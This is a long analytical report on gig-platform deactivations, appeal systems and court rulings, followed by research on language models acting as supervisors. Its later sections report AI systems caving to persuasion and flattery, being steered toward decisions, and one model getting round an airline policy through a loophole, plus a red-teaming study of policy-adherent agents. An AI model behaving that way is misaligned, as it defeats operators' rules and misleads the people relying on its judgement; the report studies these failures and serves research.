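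## What gig platforms and warehouses show about penalties and appeals

The dispute over who should judge the courier depends partly on how often platforms penalise people wrongly and how often appeals correct this. Platforms have the records needed to answer both questions but publish few of them, so outsiders must rely on surveys, court cases and a few appeal systems that someone other than the platform helps to run. Most of this evidence is about software that counts, ranks or flags workers, with people involved somewhere in the process, and very little is about language models.

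### What workers say in surveys

In 2022 the drivers' association Rideshare Drivers United and a civil rights group surveyed 810 current and former Uber and Lyft drivers in California. The association's report, *Fired by an App* (2023), reports that two-thirds of them had lost access to an app at least once, temporarily or permanently. That figure is a poor estimate for California drivers in general, because the association sent the survey to its members and their contacts and advertised it on Facebook, and it acknowledges that deactivated drivers may have been more likely to answer. The survey is more useful for learning what happened to drivers after they lost access.

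About 30% of the deactivated drivers said the company never gave a reason. Among those given one, 42% said it was a customer complaint and 10% a low rating. Only about one in ten got their account back by appealing, but many of the others had never appealed. Of the deactivated Uber drivers, 40% said the company had not told them enough about how to appeal. Another 9% appealed and heard nothing, 9% got an answer but felt that Uber had not seriously considered their case, and 10% won. If those last three groups include everyone who appealed, 10 out of 28 succeeded, or 36%. The same calculation for Lyft gives 45%. These rough figures suggest that many drivers lost their chance of reinstatement before any reviewer saw their case.

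Several drivers said they had offered dashcam footage that nobody would look at. James Jordan, who had driven for Uber since 2016, said he learned the grounds for his deactivation only by going to small claims court. Another driver, Mr Chen, returned a phone left in his car by a passenger, who then accused him of blackmail. He offered Lyft a video and his messages with the passenger, but lost his appeal. These are the drivers' own accounts, and the footage might not have helped them, but a reviewer who declines to watch it cannot know whether it would have.

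Drivers who spoke no English were more likely to have lost access (86%) than fluent speakers (61%). This fits the fear that people who express themselves poorly do worse when they have to plead their case. However, only about 24 drivers in the sample spoke no English, and the gap may instead exist because passengers complained about them more. Uber and Lyft both rejected the report. The Root quotes Uber as saying that its human staff evaluate each case in detail before deciding, and Lyft as saying that the report did not reflect most drivers' experience.

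In Human Rights Watch's Texas survey, nearly half of the deactivated workers said the platform later cleared them, but that was fewer than 20 people. The group's report, *The Gig Trap* (2025), explains that 1,028 people opened the questionnaire between December 2022 and March 2023, and that 127 responses remained after the researchers removed ineligible, fraudulent and extreme ones. Of those 127 respondents, 40 had lost access to an app. Rideshare Drivers United recruited the participants and hired a platform worker in each of three cities to hand out flyers in places such as restaurants and airports. Human Rights Watch says the results do not apply to platform workers in general.

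It nevertheless treats the result as a sign of a high error rate. The result may overstate that rate if some platforms were suspending people as a precaution while they investigated, although a worker loses the same income either way. It may also understate the rate, because the count leaves out anyone whom a platform wrongly deactivated and never cleared.

Interviews for the same report show how appeal figures can leave out mistakes. Shipt, a grocery delivery company, told Sandra C. that more than 10% of her deliveries were late and that she had to take an online course on punctuality. Her screenshots showed one late delivery in over 60 that month. She thought the course would be less trouble than an appeal, so she took it. Shipt then deactivated her account for not completing the course, and she had to take it twice more before she got the account back. She estimated that she lost hundreds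 of dollars in a week. Shipt's appeal figures would not include its original mistake, because she never appealed it.

### Opposite figures from New York

*New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* (Khafagy, 2025) describes a survey of about 340 deactivated drivers in New York City. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance collected the answers, and a civil rights organisation analysed them. Of the 154 Uber drivers who had appealed, 95% were still locked out. The Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber partly funds, represents drivers before a review panel that Uber runs. The Guild replied that more than 4,000 drivers had got their accounts back through its process in a year, and that this was 90% of the cases it had opened.

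Both figures could be correct. A driver who is back at work within a week has little reason to fill in a survey about deactivation, so the alliance probably reached mostly people who had lost. The guild's cases may also have been easier to win. A guild spokesperson told Work-Bites' *NYC App-Based Drivers* that drivers often lose their accounts over late vehicle inspections or missing licence papers, and can return once they sort these out. False accusations by passengers are harder to deal with. Uber could not confirm the 4,000 and said the guild's cases might include old ones.

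If a driver's inspection really was late, getting the account back after a new inspection does not show that the company made a mistake. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many deactivations were wrongful. Uber added that fewer than 2% of its New York drivers had permanently lost their accounts in the first half of 2025, mostly over fraud or safety. That figure measures how common permanent deactivation is, but not how many of those drivers deserved it.

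### Why an overturn rate can mislead

Even an accurate overturn rate leaves out most of what matters. Suppose a platform deactivates 10,000 workers in a year, 500 of them wrongly. Fifty of the 500 appeal, as do 190 of the 9,500 who were rightly deactivated. Reviewers reverse 60% of the wrongful decisions they see and mistakenly reverse 5% of the correct ones.

| | Wrongly deactivated | Rightly deactivated | Total |
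|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivations | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 50 | 190 | 240 |
| Reversals (on average) | 30 | 9.5 | 39.5 |

The overturn rate is 39.5 ÷ 240, or about 16%, while the true error rate is 5%. Treating the overturn rate as the error rate would therefore overstate the platform's mistakes about threefold. But the platform has corrected only 30 of its 500 wrongful deactivations, or 6%. The other 470 workers are still locked out, 450 of them because they never appealed.

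Now suppose the platform puts a clear appeal button in the app, and five times as many people in each group use it. Reviewers correct 150 wrongful deactivations instead of 30, but the overturn rate is still about 16%. An operator that watched only this rate would conclude that the button had made no difference.

The overturn rate can also make a platform look worse for being open. If the platform shows workers the evidence against them, many who know they are guilty may not bother to appeal. If only 50 guilty workers appeal instead of 190, and everything else stays as in the table, the overturn rate doubles to about 33%, even though the platform makes as many mistakes as before.

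Estimating the error rate requires re-examining a random sample of all deactivations, including those nobody appealed. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 400 files would usually give an estimate between 3% and 7%, provided the reviewers had enough information to recognise a mistake. None of the surveys or company statements above is based on such a sample.

### A ranking that ignored reasons

Courts can examine how a penalty system works even when nobody knows how often it goes wrong. Three Italian unions won their case against Deliveroo in Bologna without having to produce a rider who had lost shifts, because the tribunal looked at the likely effect of the company's rules.

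Riders booked the following week's shifts on Mondays. Those with the best statistics could book from 11 a.m., the next group from 3 p.m. and everyone else from 5 p.m., when most of the good shifts had gone. One statistic measured how often a rider worked at the busiest weekend hours. The other measured reliability, and it fell if a rider missed a booked shift without cancelling at least 24 hours ahead. It fell by the same amount whether the rider had overslept, stayed at home with a feverish child or gone on strike.

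On 31 December 2020, the tribunal found indirect discrimination against workers who took part in union action, meaning that a rule which looked neutral put this protected group at a disadvantage. Deliveroo had argued that it treated everyone alike, but its system made allowances for certain accidents at work and for faults in the app. The tribunal concluded that the company could take reasons into account and had chosen to give no weight to any reasons beyond these. It awarded the unions €50,000. Deliveroo had already stopped using the system.

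This case is awkward for supporters of uniform rules. Deliveroo in effect had a list of accepted excuses and applied it consistently, but the list was so short that the rule was unlawful. A longer list could have solved the problem, so the ruling does not show that software must weigh each excuse individually.

The Deliveroo riders also suffered a penalty without receiving a decision they could appeal. They kept their accounts but found fewer shifts. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) points out that a worker's calendar may be empty because the platform has lowered their ranking, because demand has fallen, or because clients have chosen someone else. To identify the cause, a reviewer needs dated records of each ranking change and of the work available at the time.

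American workers told Human Rights Watch of similar losses. Isabel H., who shopped for Shipt in Houston, got one star from a customer because the shop had run out of many items. She was then offered less work, and it took her two weeks to recover. Juan D. delivered parcels for Amazon Flex, the company's service for self-employed drivers. One day he set off an hour late because the warehouse was behind schedule. He worked past the end of his shift but could not reach one address. Amazon lowered his standing from "Fair" to "At-Risk", the level at which drivers may lose their accounts, and he said his emails explaining what had happened made no difference. Amazon told Human Rights Watch that a human is always involved when it terminates a Flex driver. By then, though, the driver's standing may already reflect several incidents like this one that nobody has reviewed.

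### When a company says a human decided

In April 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal ruled on claims by drivers for Uber and for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. Some of the Uber drivers had lost their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber said software had only flagged suspicious activity and a specialist team in Kraków had investigated before deciding. A lower court had accepted this in 2021.

The appeal court found that Uber had not shown the team's involvement to be much more than symbolic. The company had not explained the staff's qualifications, and nobody had heard the drivers' side before the decision. The court therefore treated the deactivations as automated decisions under the EU's data protection law, which entitled the drivers to an explanation of the reasoning. In the Ola case, it reached a similar conclusion about software that scored drivers on the probability of fraud.

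The rulings gave the drivers a right to information but did not restore their accounts. Still, the court made the company prove that its staff had influenced the outcome. The drivers could hardly have proved the opposite, since they could not see what the staff in Kraków did.

Uber's *Driver access to the platform* (2023), a presentation to Minnesota officials, states that the company bans nobody over a safety report without human review. The Amsterdam cases concerned fraud, not safety reports, so they do not contradict this promise. But the promise alone would not have satisfied the Amsterdam court, because it does not establish what the reviewer reads or how often she disagrees with the software.

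Sebastian Galassi, a rider for the delivery platform Glovo, died in a road accident in Florence while making a delivery in 2022. Soon afterwards, his account received an automatic message saying that the company had deactivated it because he had not complied with the terms and conditions. After his death, Italy's data protection authority opened an investigation that examined what the platform tells its workers. In November 2024, it fined Glovo's Italian company, Foodinho, €5 million.

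The authority found that Foodinho used automated systems to score riders, assign them orders and exclude them from the platform, without properly ensuring that they could reach a human or contest the result. It ordered the company to rewrite its deactivation messages and banned it from using facial recognition to check riders' identities. The authority had already fined Foodinho €2.6 million in 2021, partly for how it used algorithms to manage riders.

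The message to Galassi could not deprive him of income. But it shows that the software required very little information to send a message accusing someone of breaking the rules, so a living rider in hospital could have received the same one.

### Amazon's warehouses

Amazon's warehouse workers are employees, with managers in the same building. In 2018 a lawyer for the company described its productivity system in a letter to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the right to organise. The letter, which The Verge published in 2019, concerned a Baltimore warehouse that had dismissed about 300 full-time workers for low productivity in roughly a year. The lawyer wrote that the system measured each worker's rate and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" without input from supervisors. When the letter became public, Amazon said that supervisors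 could override the process.

Both statements can be true, and how much protection the override offers depends on how often supervisors have time to use it. Reuters found in court records that Amazon issued more than 13,000 "disciplines", which included warnings, suspensions and dismissals, at its Staten Island warehouse in the year to April 2020, or around 36 a day. The warehouse had about 5,300 employees. A New Jersey warehouse with some 4,200 workers issued more than 15,000, while one in Connecticut with 4,800 issued just over 5,000. Because so many people joined and left during the year, the number per person was lower than these totals suggest.

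According to personnel files that Amazon handed over, one worker in New Jersey had beaten his target for weeks but received a warning about possible termination when his rate fell to 94% of it. A worker in New York picked more than 15,800 items correctly in a week and got a notice for four mistakes. Amazon said that these notices did not reflect its current policies, that it now averages inactive time over a longer period, and that some managers had wrongly disciplined workers they should have coached. The records do not show how many of the 13,000 disciplinary actions were mistaken or how many a supervisor cancelled.

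In the first months of the pandemic, Amazon tried to be lenient by offering workers unlimited unpaid time off and flexible personal leave. But The New York Times' *The Amazon That Customers Don't See* (2021) found that the system handling leave at the Staten Island warehouse jammed and sent out a "blizzard" of notices accusing workers of abandoning their jobs. Human resources staff had to rush to keep people from being fired.

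Dan Cavagnaro took leave from Amazon and sent a doctor's note suggesting that he return in June, but he could not reach anyone to arrange his return. The attendance system recorded him as absent without explanation, and Amazon dismissed him in July. Nobody answered his last email, in which he wrote in capital letters that he wished to remain employed. After reporters asked about him, Amazon offered him his job back and said it should have handled the case better. It acknowledged that it had dismissed others by mistake but would not say how many.

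Amazon had granted Cavagnaro leave, so under its own rules he needed no exception. The software counted his absences because it did not take the leave into account, not because anyone had found his excuse too weak. A language model given the same attendance record would have had the same unexplained absences to work from. To do better, it would have needed access to the leave file, or an instruction to ask him before treating his silence as resignation.

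Human managers at Amazon did not always believe workers either. Roshawn Heslop, a worker at the Connecticut warehouse, left his post and told a manager that he had gone to fetch a tool. According to company records, the manager doubted this. Heslop swore at him, and later told human resources that he sometimes took walks because of a health condition. The manager emailed three times to encourage the company to discipline Heslop for his language, and it eventually put him on probation.

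### Seattle's appeals for drivers

Seattle's 2021 ordinance was the first in the United States to give ride-hailing drivers a legal right to challenge a deactivation, according to *Deactivation with and without Representation*, a University of Washington study. The city paid a nonprofit, Drivers Union, to represent drivers.

Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report* describes a couple from Gambia who had bought a new car for $50,000 so that both could drive full-time. The company closed their account over "fraudulent documents". They checked their papers and found that the mechanic who inspected the car had written its model year as 2021 instead of 2022. He apologised and issued a new form, which they sent in with an explanation. The company answered that it had carefully reviewed the account, did not tolerate fraud and would not change its decision.

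This appeal had everything a simple form can provide, including a reply. But the company seems to have asked only whether the first document was wrong, which nobody disputed. It could have found out why the document was wrong by calling the mechanic.

In the second half of 2021, Drivers Union represented 479 drivers. Background checks and customer complaints each accounted for 27% of the cases, and document problems for 18%. Some drivers had stopped working during the pandemic and could not renew their permits because the county's system had effectively stalled for four months. A background check might turn up an accident that was not the driver's fault. The companies alleged no serious misconduct in about 86% of cases. Drivers Union complained that the companies were giving less and less information, often citing only a "violation of community guidelines" without a date or an incident.

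By the end of the year, 140 drivers, or 29% of those represented, had their accounts back, though many cases were probably still open. *FareShare* (2025), which describes a tool for calculating drivers' lost wages, reports that over the longer period from July 2021 to December 2023, 80% of the drivers who qualified for representation had their deactivations overturned.

This 80% can't be compared directly with the one in ten who won in California. The California figure covers all deactivated drivers in the survey, including those who never appealed, while the Seattle figure leaves out drivers who did not qualify for help. Representation probably did help, since a lawyer can demand records and find the mechanic, but we can't tell how much from these two figures. The 80% also doesn't mean that four in five of all deactivations in Seattle were wrong.

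The University of Washington researchers also found that drivers of colour got their accounts back at a higher rate than white drivers, and concluded that companies had more often deactivated drivers of colour over problems that could be resolved. The Columbian's *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* quotes Lyft's objection that the study looked only at cases in the arbitration process and ignored drivers who asked the company directly. The objection is fair, because if white drivers with simple problems more often settled them through company support staff, the cases left for arbitration would show the same pattern without any bias in the original decisions.

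A state law replaced the city's system in January 2023. Each company must now agree an appeal process with a driver resource centre, a nonprofit experienced in representing drivers. The process must require just cause for deactivation, set deadlines, and give the decision to a panel that includes a neutral person whom both sides accept. The Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Uber drivers in Washington state gain appeal rights under first-in-nation agreement* (2023) announced Uber's agreement that September.

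A driver who wins can recover lost pay with 12% interest. *FareShare* explains that the amount depends on her average daily earnings over the 12 weeks before she lost access. If the company neither supplies its earnings data nor accepts the centre's figures, she gets $200 a day instead. A company that deactivated a driver who averaged $120 a day will therefore save money by producing its records.

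### Delivery workers in Seattle, and Australia's tribunal

Seattle passed a separate ordinance for delivery and other app-based workers, which took effect in January 2025. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights (ABWDR) Ordinance Notice of Rights*, a company must usually give workers 14 days' notice, with its reasons and all the records it relied on. It must investigate first and show that the worker more likely than not broke its policy. It must also apply its rules consistently and consider "the circumstances of your work". A company can deactivate a worker immediately only for serious misconduct or when the law requires it.

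These rules would help the courier whose child went to hospital. Before losing her account, she would learn which four deliveries counted against her, and the company would have to consider why two of them were late. If it still deactivated her, she would have to use its internal procedure before she could complain to the city or sue.

However, until the end of May 2027 the city may enforce only some of the procedural duties, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*. It can check whether the company followed the required steps, but the worker would have to go to court to argue that the company gave too little weight to her child's illness.

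Uber and Instacart tried to block Seattle's ordinance, but a federal appeals court refused in March 2026. It held that the law regulates conduct, the closing of accounts, rather than speech, and that its standards are clear enough. Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge* (2026) reports that 249 workers had sought information about the law in its first 14 months. The office had helped more than 30 get back to work and had made companies repeat the process in more than 20 cases. These numbers are small, perhaps because companies settle complaints themselves or few workers know about the law. A proposed class action accuses DoorDash of routinely skipping the fair investigation that the ordinance requires, according to *Class Action Claims DoorDash Deactivated Seattle Delivery Drivers Without Due Process*.

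Australia instead gave platform workers access to a national tribunal, the Fair Work Commission, which already heard employees' claims of unfair dismissal. Since February 2025, workers who have used a platform regularly for at least six months and earn less than a set limit have been able to claim unfair deactivation. They have 21 days to apply. The commission considers whether the platform had a valid reason and whether it followed a government code on warnings, reasons and the chance to respond. If the worker wins, the commission can order the platform to restore the account and make up lost pay.

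| | Washington State | Seattle | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers covered | Ride-hailing drivers | Delivery and other app-based workers, but not ride-hailing drivers | Platform workers with six months' regular work and earnings below a limit |
| What the worker can argue | The company lacked just cause | The deactivation was unwarranted, or the company skipped a required step | The company had no valid reason or used an unfair process |
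| Main time limit | Deadlines set in each company's agreement | 14 days' notice before most deactivations | 21 days to apply |
| Who decides | A panel with a neutral member | The company first, then the city on procedure or a court | The Fair Work Commission |

The Australian time limit could be hard on a worker who spends the first three weeks writing to customer support. The six-month rule excludes newcomers, who are probably more likely to break a rule they have not understood. But the commission can consider whether the platform's reason was good enough, which Seattle's labour office cannot yet do.

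Workers elsewhere in the United States mostly depend on whatever their platform offers. New York City passed a law against deactivating drivers without notice, but *Ride-hailing platforms block NYC's new driver deactivation protections* (Stephens, 2026) reported in July that Uber and Lyft had blocked it. The companies argued that the constitution protects their contractual right to dismiss drivers at any time. In California, Proposition 22 requires companies to have an appeals process, but Rideshare Drivers United sued Uber in April 2026, alleging that drivers still lose their accounts without one (Wallace, 2026, *Rideshare Drivers United Sues Uber*).

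## How current models handle excuses and rule-breaking

Most of the workers described so far lost work to software that could not have understood an explanation. A language model can read an explanation, but it still has to tell a good excuse from a bad one and notice when a worker has broken a rule. In the best-known case of a language model supervising real employees, the model forgot its own rule and did not consider dismissal until people prompted it.

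### The shop in San Francisco

Luna, the AI agent that runs Andon Market, wrote the shop's employee handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). This rule is similar to the courier platform's, but it starts with a warning. Luna wrote the rule six days before hiring the worker who later broke it, reports TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarised an article in The Decoder.

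That worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna formally recorded six of the late arrivals and let the other eleven pass. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes how the worker also asked to buy snacks with the company card. Luna agreed and then changed its mind, but the worker bought them anyway. On another day Luna told the worker to "STOP" because the shop would have been empty if the worker left.

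Andon Labs says the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. The company's staff eventually asked Luna to make "a deep memory search" for the guidelines and to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". Luna found the rule but proposed only a warning. A staff member then pointed out that the worker had already had several formal talks and a written warning. Luna reviewed the whole history, listed the lateness, misuse of the card, ignored instructions and general unreliability, and recommended dismissal. It offered a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan as an alternative.

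Luna advised that a person deliver the news in a conversation, according to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026). People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Ynet News' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that Andon Labs' policy is to step in only when Luna makes an illegal or unethical decision. Here its staff stepped in twice before there was any dismissal to review, and whether someone is "really the right fit" is a leading question. The case is therefore good evidence that a model will recommend dismissal when people steer it that way, but not that it would do so unprompted. Andon Labs acknowledged that it had to remind Luna to act, and its co-founder Lukas Petersson said that a human manager would have dismissed the worker much earlier.

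### Where the accounts conflict

The Star and TechFeed say Luna ran on Claude Opus 4.8, but The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's mid-sized models. Both could be right if Andon Labs changed the model during the shop's first four months. In that case, one model would have overlooked the lateness and another would have recommended dismissal.

Reports also differ on the warnings. The Next Web writes that Luna issued progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months. But TechFeed reports that Andon Labs had earlier counted 27 unexcused late arrivals and no warnings at Andon Market and a Stockholm café run by another agent, Mona. In the same count, the two agents had approved all 26 leave requests. Luna may have issued the warnings after that count. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that a staff member had to tell the model about the earlier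 warnings, so Luna had probably lost track of those as well as the handbook. The Artifice's account is satire.

A lenient manager can still be bad for staff. One of the dismissed worker's colleagues told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had, and called Luna "a damn near non-entity". He also found the dismissed worker unreliable and strange to work with, and worried that Luna was failing to make the shop profitable. Others quoted by Ynet News found working under an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting". Luna also approved shifts seven days in a row, which may have broken California labour law.

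### Memory, initiative and judgement

Luna failed in at least two ways in handling the lateness. The first was memory, as it forgot the handbook and apparently the warnings. According to The Next Web, it had also lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened and emailed every employee asking someone to come in. The second was initiative. The formal talks and written warning had not stopped the lateness, and even a manager with no handbook would have wondered whether to go further, but Luna did not consider dismissal until somebody asked.

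A failure of judgement is harder to find. When Luna proposed a warning, it had just reread a rule under which a warning comes first, and it did not know that the worker had already received one. Once it had the rest of the record, it moved to dismissal, the next step in the handbook. Given what it knew, Luna applied its rule correctly both times, though someone might think dismissal too harsh or two months late.

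These problems need different remedies. An operator can address the memory problem by giving the model the handbook and the worker's full record every time it considers a case. It can address the lack of initiative with a counter, which the courier platform's software already has. A counter would have opened a case at the third late arrival, and the model could then have asked the worker for an explanation. Neither change would help a model that accepts whatever the worker tells it.

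Giving an agent more room to store information may not be enough to keep it reliable over long runs. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested models on a simulated vending-machine business. Over long runs, the models forgot orders and misread delivery schedules, and some never recovered. These breakdowns did not cluster around the point where the model's working memory filled up, so a lack of space probably did not cause them. The models dated from early 2025 or before, and their successors can work on a task for far longer, but Luna's experience suggests that the weakness remained in the summer of 2026.

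Models may also lean towards doing nothing. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave moral dilemmas to people and to several models. The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Most also tended to answer "no", so their advice changed with the wording of the question. A model with this bias might say no when asked whether to suspend the courier, and no again when asked whether to excuse her. An operator can avoid this by asking the model to choose between named outcomes.

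### Replaying the dismissal

Andon Labs then gave the same situation to seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal in all three runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra never did, and Andon Labs did not explain why. TechFeed reports that more capable models chose dismissal more consistently. After someone on X predicted that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would not fire the worker, Andon Labs tested it and found that it recommended dismissal in 20% of runs. This result fits GPT-4o's reputation for flattering its users, but GPT-4o is also much weaker than the other models and may have understood less of the record.

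Three runs are weak evidence about any one model. A model that recommends dismissal 37% of the time would still do so in all three runs about one time in twenty. One that recommends it half the time would not do so in any of the three runs one time in eight, so GPT-5.6 Terra may be less lenient than it looks. The pattern across all seven models is stronger evidence. If each model had a 50% chance of recommending dismissal in each run, the chance that four or more would recommend it every time would be only about six in a thousand.

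But the 21 runs all concern one worker, so they show how severe the models were in this case, not how accurate they are. Dismissal and the final warning that Luna offered as an alternative were both defensible, so a model that preferred the warning might still have understood the record. Testing whether models can tell a good excuse from a bad one would require a second version of the case in which the worker had a good reason for the same 17 late arrivals, such as a medical condition reported at the start. A model would be too rigid if it dismissed the worker in both versions and too lenient if it did so in neither.

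Petersson said in an Inc. article, reprinted by The Star, that developers increasingly train models to be "ruthless" in following goals, and that people may not want such models as bosses. The replays are consistent with that worry, since the more capable models were more likely to dismiss, but they are equally consistent with those models being better at reading a long record and applying a clear rule to it.

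The search for a replacement makes the first explanation less likely. Luna recommended a candidate who had missed the original interview and had changed jobs often. In 21 replays with the same range of models, the models recommended hiring this candidate every time and treated the many short jobs as a sign of broad experience. After Andon Labs reminded them of what the dismissed worker had done, the models recommended checking references first in 18 of the 21 runs. Luna could not reach any of the referees, but it gave the candidate a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring, as did the models in 17 of the 21 replays. Only Andon Labs' requirement of one successful reference check prevented the hire.

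Most of the models enforced the rule when they had it in writing along with a full record. When they had only a general aim, such as finding a good employee, they accepted the most favourable reading of whatever the person offered. This pattern explains both results more simply than ruthlessness does, since ruthless managers would probably not have read the candidate's history so generously. One dismissal and one candidate cannot establish it, but research on models as judges and as conversation partners suggests the same.

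### Models as judges

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic, in ways irrelevant to the law, and whether the decision under appeal agreed with precedent. The human judges responded to sympathy and hardly at all to precedent, while GPT-4o did the reverse. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to behave more like the human judges, but none worked. They concluded that it was a formalist, a judge who applies the law as written and disregards everything else.

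*Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated the exercise with a newer model, GPT-5. It used an experiment in which 61 federal judges had decided which state's law should govern a claim over a car accident, some under a firm rule and others under a more flexible standard. GPT-5 reached the legally correct answer every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges. Neither the model nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

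These results will encourage supporters of uniform rules. If a defendant's charm doesn't affect a model's decisions, a courier's probably won't either. That would remove one of the main objections to discretion, which is that it rewards people who plead well. The results are also relevant to Schauer's concern about error, since on this evidence a model departs from the law less often than a judge does.

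These results are less encouraging for anyone who hopes that a model will show mercy. Human judges sometimes depart from the law out of carelessness, and sometimes because they see that the legally correct answer would be unjust. An experiment that scores every departure as an error cannot distinguish the two. The models tested in a 2025 study of fine-tuning on exceptions would not buy flour that cost one cent more than a ten-dollar limit, though no sensible shopper would want the limit followed that strictly.

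Sympathy in the war crimes case was also legally irrelevant, so a good judge should have ignored it. A hospital visit by a courier's child is different, because it bears on whether the courier was to blame for being late. Whether a model gives it weight may depend on whether the rule allows it to. If the rule set a limit of three late deliveries with no exceptions, a formalist would suspend her. If it excused lateness "caused by an emergency that a reasonable person would have put first", the same formalist would have to decide whether the hospital visit qualified. GPT-5 did well with both the flexible standard and the firm rule, so an operator that wants its AI supervisor to make exceptions should probably write that power into the rule rather than rely on the model to be lenient.

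Different models will still apply such a clause differently. Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen had seven models judge more than 10,000 everyday disputes from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly (*Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, 2025). Each model's judgments were fairly consistent, but the models often disagreed with one another and with the forum's users. A single model might therefore treat couriers more equally than a group of managers would, but that treatment could change if the operator switched to another model.

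### When the worker argues back

In the judges' experiments, the model received a complete file and had to make a decision. But a courier who is about to lose her account will reply to whatever the AI supervisor tells her, perhaps several times.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an AI called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's office. Staff goaded it into selling tungsten cubes and other goods at a substantial loss. The finances improved after Anthropic upgraded the model for a second phase, but The Next Web notes that the company still found it worryingly naive about contracts and impostors.

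In *SycEval* (2025), Aaron Fanous and colleagues measured this tendency more systematically by asking three models questions about mathematics and medicine and then disputing their answers. The models gave way in 58% of cases, changing a wrong answer to a right one in about 44% of all cases and a right answer to a wrong one in about 15%. Giving way is often correct, and an AI supervisor that never changed its mind could not help a courier with a genuine objection. More worryingly, objections that cited a source were the most likely to make the models abandon correct answers, so a forged hospital letter might sway an AI supervisor in the same way.

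Those questions had correct answers, but questions about excuses often don't. *ELEPHANT*, a 2025 study of 11 models by Myra Cheng and colleagues, came closer to a workplace dispute. It described moral conflicts from one person's side and then from the other's. In 48% of cases, the models told both people that they had done nothing wrong. If a courier complains that a restaurant kept her waiting, and the restaurant complains that she came late, a model with this habit may agree with both. Nobody will notice the contradiction unless they compare the two conversations.

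Ordinary persuasion techniques work too. In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), Lennart Meincke and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to insult the user or explain how to make a regulated drug, both of which it was supposed to refuse. Across 28,000 conversations, it complied 33% of the time when they simply asked and 72% of the time when they used a technique such as flattery or an appeal to authority. Getting it to agree to something milder first was especially effective. Once it had called the user a "bozo", it would go on to call the user a jerk. A worker could similarly ask an AI supervisor to overlook five minutes this week and twenty the next, then point out that it had allowed this before. Larger and newer models probably resist the crude versions better, but this sequence resembles what happened at Andon Market.

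### Service agents and their policies

Customer service is the closest commercial equivalent to hearing excuses, because the agent has a written policy and the customer wants something it forbids. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025), Itay Nakash and colleagues built a system of AI agents that played such customers and tried to make a service agent break its rules. Their most successful approach was to study the policy and shape the customer's story around it, which worked better than emotional manipulation or threats. Simple defences, such as reminding the agent of its policy, helped but did not solve the problem.

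A courier who has read the list of accepted excuses and says exactly what it requires may be a greater danger for a model than the one who pleads most movingly, whom supporters of uniform rules fear. Publishing the list makes this easier, but keeping it secret would be worse because honest couriers would not know what to report. Checking the courier's story against the delivery log is better protection.

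Agents can also get round a policy without being tricked by the customer. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described a test in which the model worked for an airline. A distressed customer wanted to change a basic economy ticket, which the airline did not allow. The model noticed that the policy let customers upgrade their cabin and let passengers in the higher cabin change their flights, so it offered to upgrade the customer and then change the flight. The test counted this as a failure because its designers had expected a refusal.

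Aristotle's idea of equity helps explain why the case is difficult. The model followed the wording of the policy but may have defeated its purpose, if the airline sells cheap tickets because nobody can change them. Or the airline may be happy to let anyone who pays for the upgrade change a flight. The model could not determine which was true without checking. If an AI supervisor used a similar workaround for a courier, such as reclassifying a late delivery as cancelled, it would be hiding an exception in the records. It would do better to grant the exception openly and give the reason.

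### Strict on paper and lenient in conversation

The same model can apply rules strictly in Posner and Saran's experiments and still give in when a user argues with it. Sungwon Kim and Daniel Khashabi tested a likely reason in *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025). In one condition, models saw an answer and a counterargument together and judged which was better. In the other, the model had given the answer itself, and the user replied with the counterargument. Models sided with the same counterargument more often when it came as a reply. Detailed arguments persuaded them more, even when the conclusion was wrong, and casual remarks swayed them more than formal critiques did.

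Developers train models both to assess material accurately and to be helpful to the person they are talking to. Reviewing a file calls only for accurate assessment. A conversation calls for both, and agreeing with the other person is often the easiest way to seem helpful. That would explain why Luna let eleven late arrivals pass while it was messaging the worker every day, then recommended dismissal when the people at Andon Labs asked it to review a record. It was arguably being agreeable both times, first to the worker and then to its employers. If so, an operator should worry about its managers' influence as much as the worker's. A depot manager who asks the AI supervisor whether a courier she dislikes is "really the right fit" may get the answer she wants.

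Models also do worse when the details of a task arrive over several messages instead of all at once, by 39% on average in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025). They tended to settle on an answer early and then failed to revise it properly. Excuses usually arrive over several messages too. A courier writes that her child is ill, mentions the hospital an hour later, and sends the admission time the next morning.

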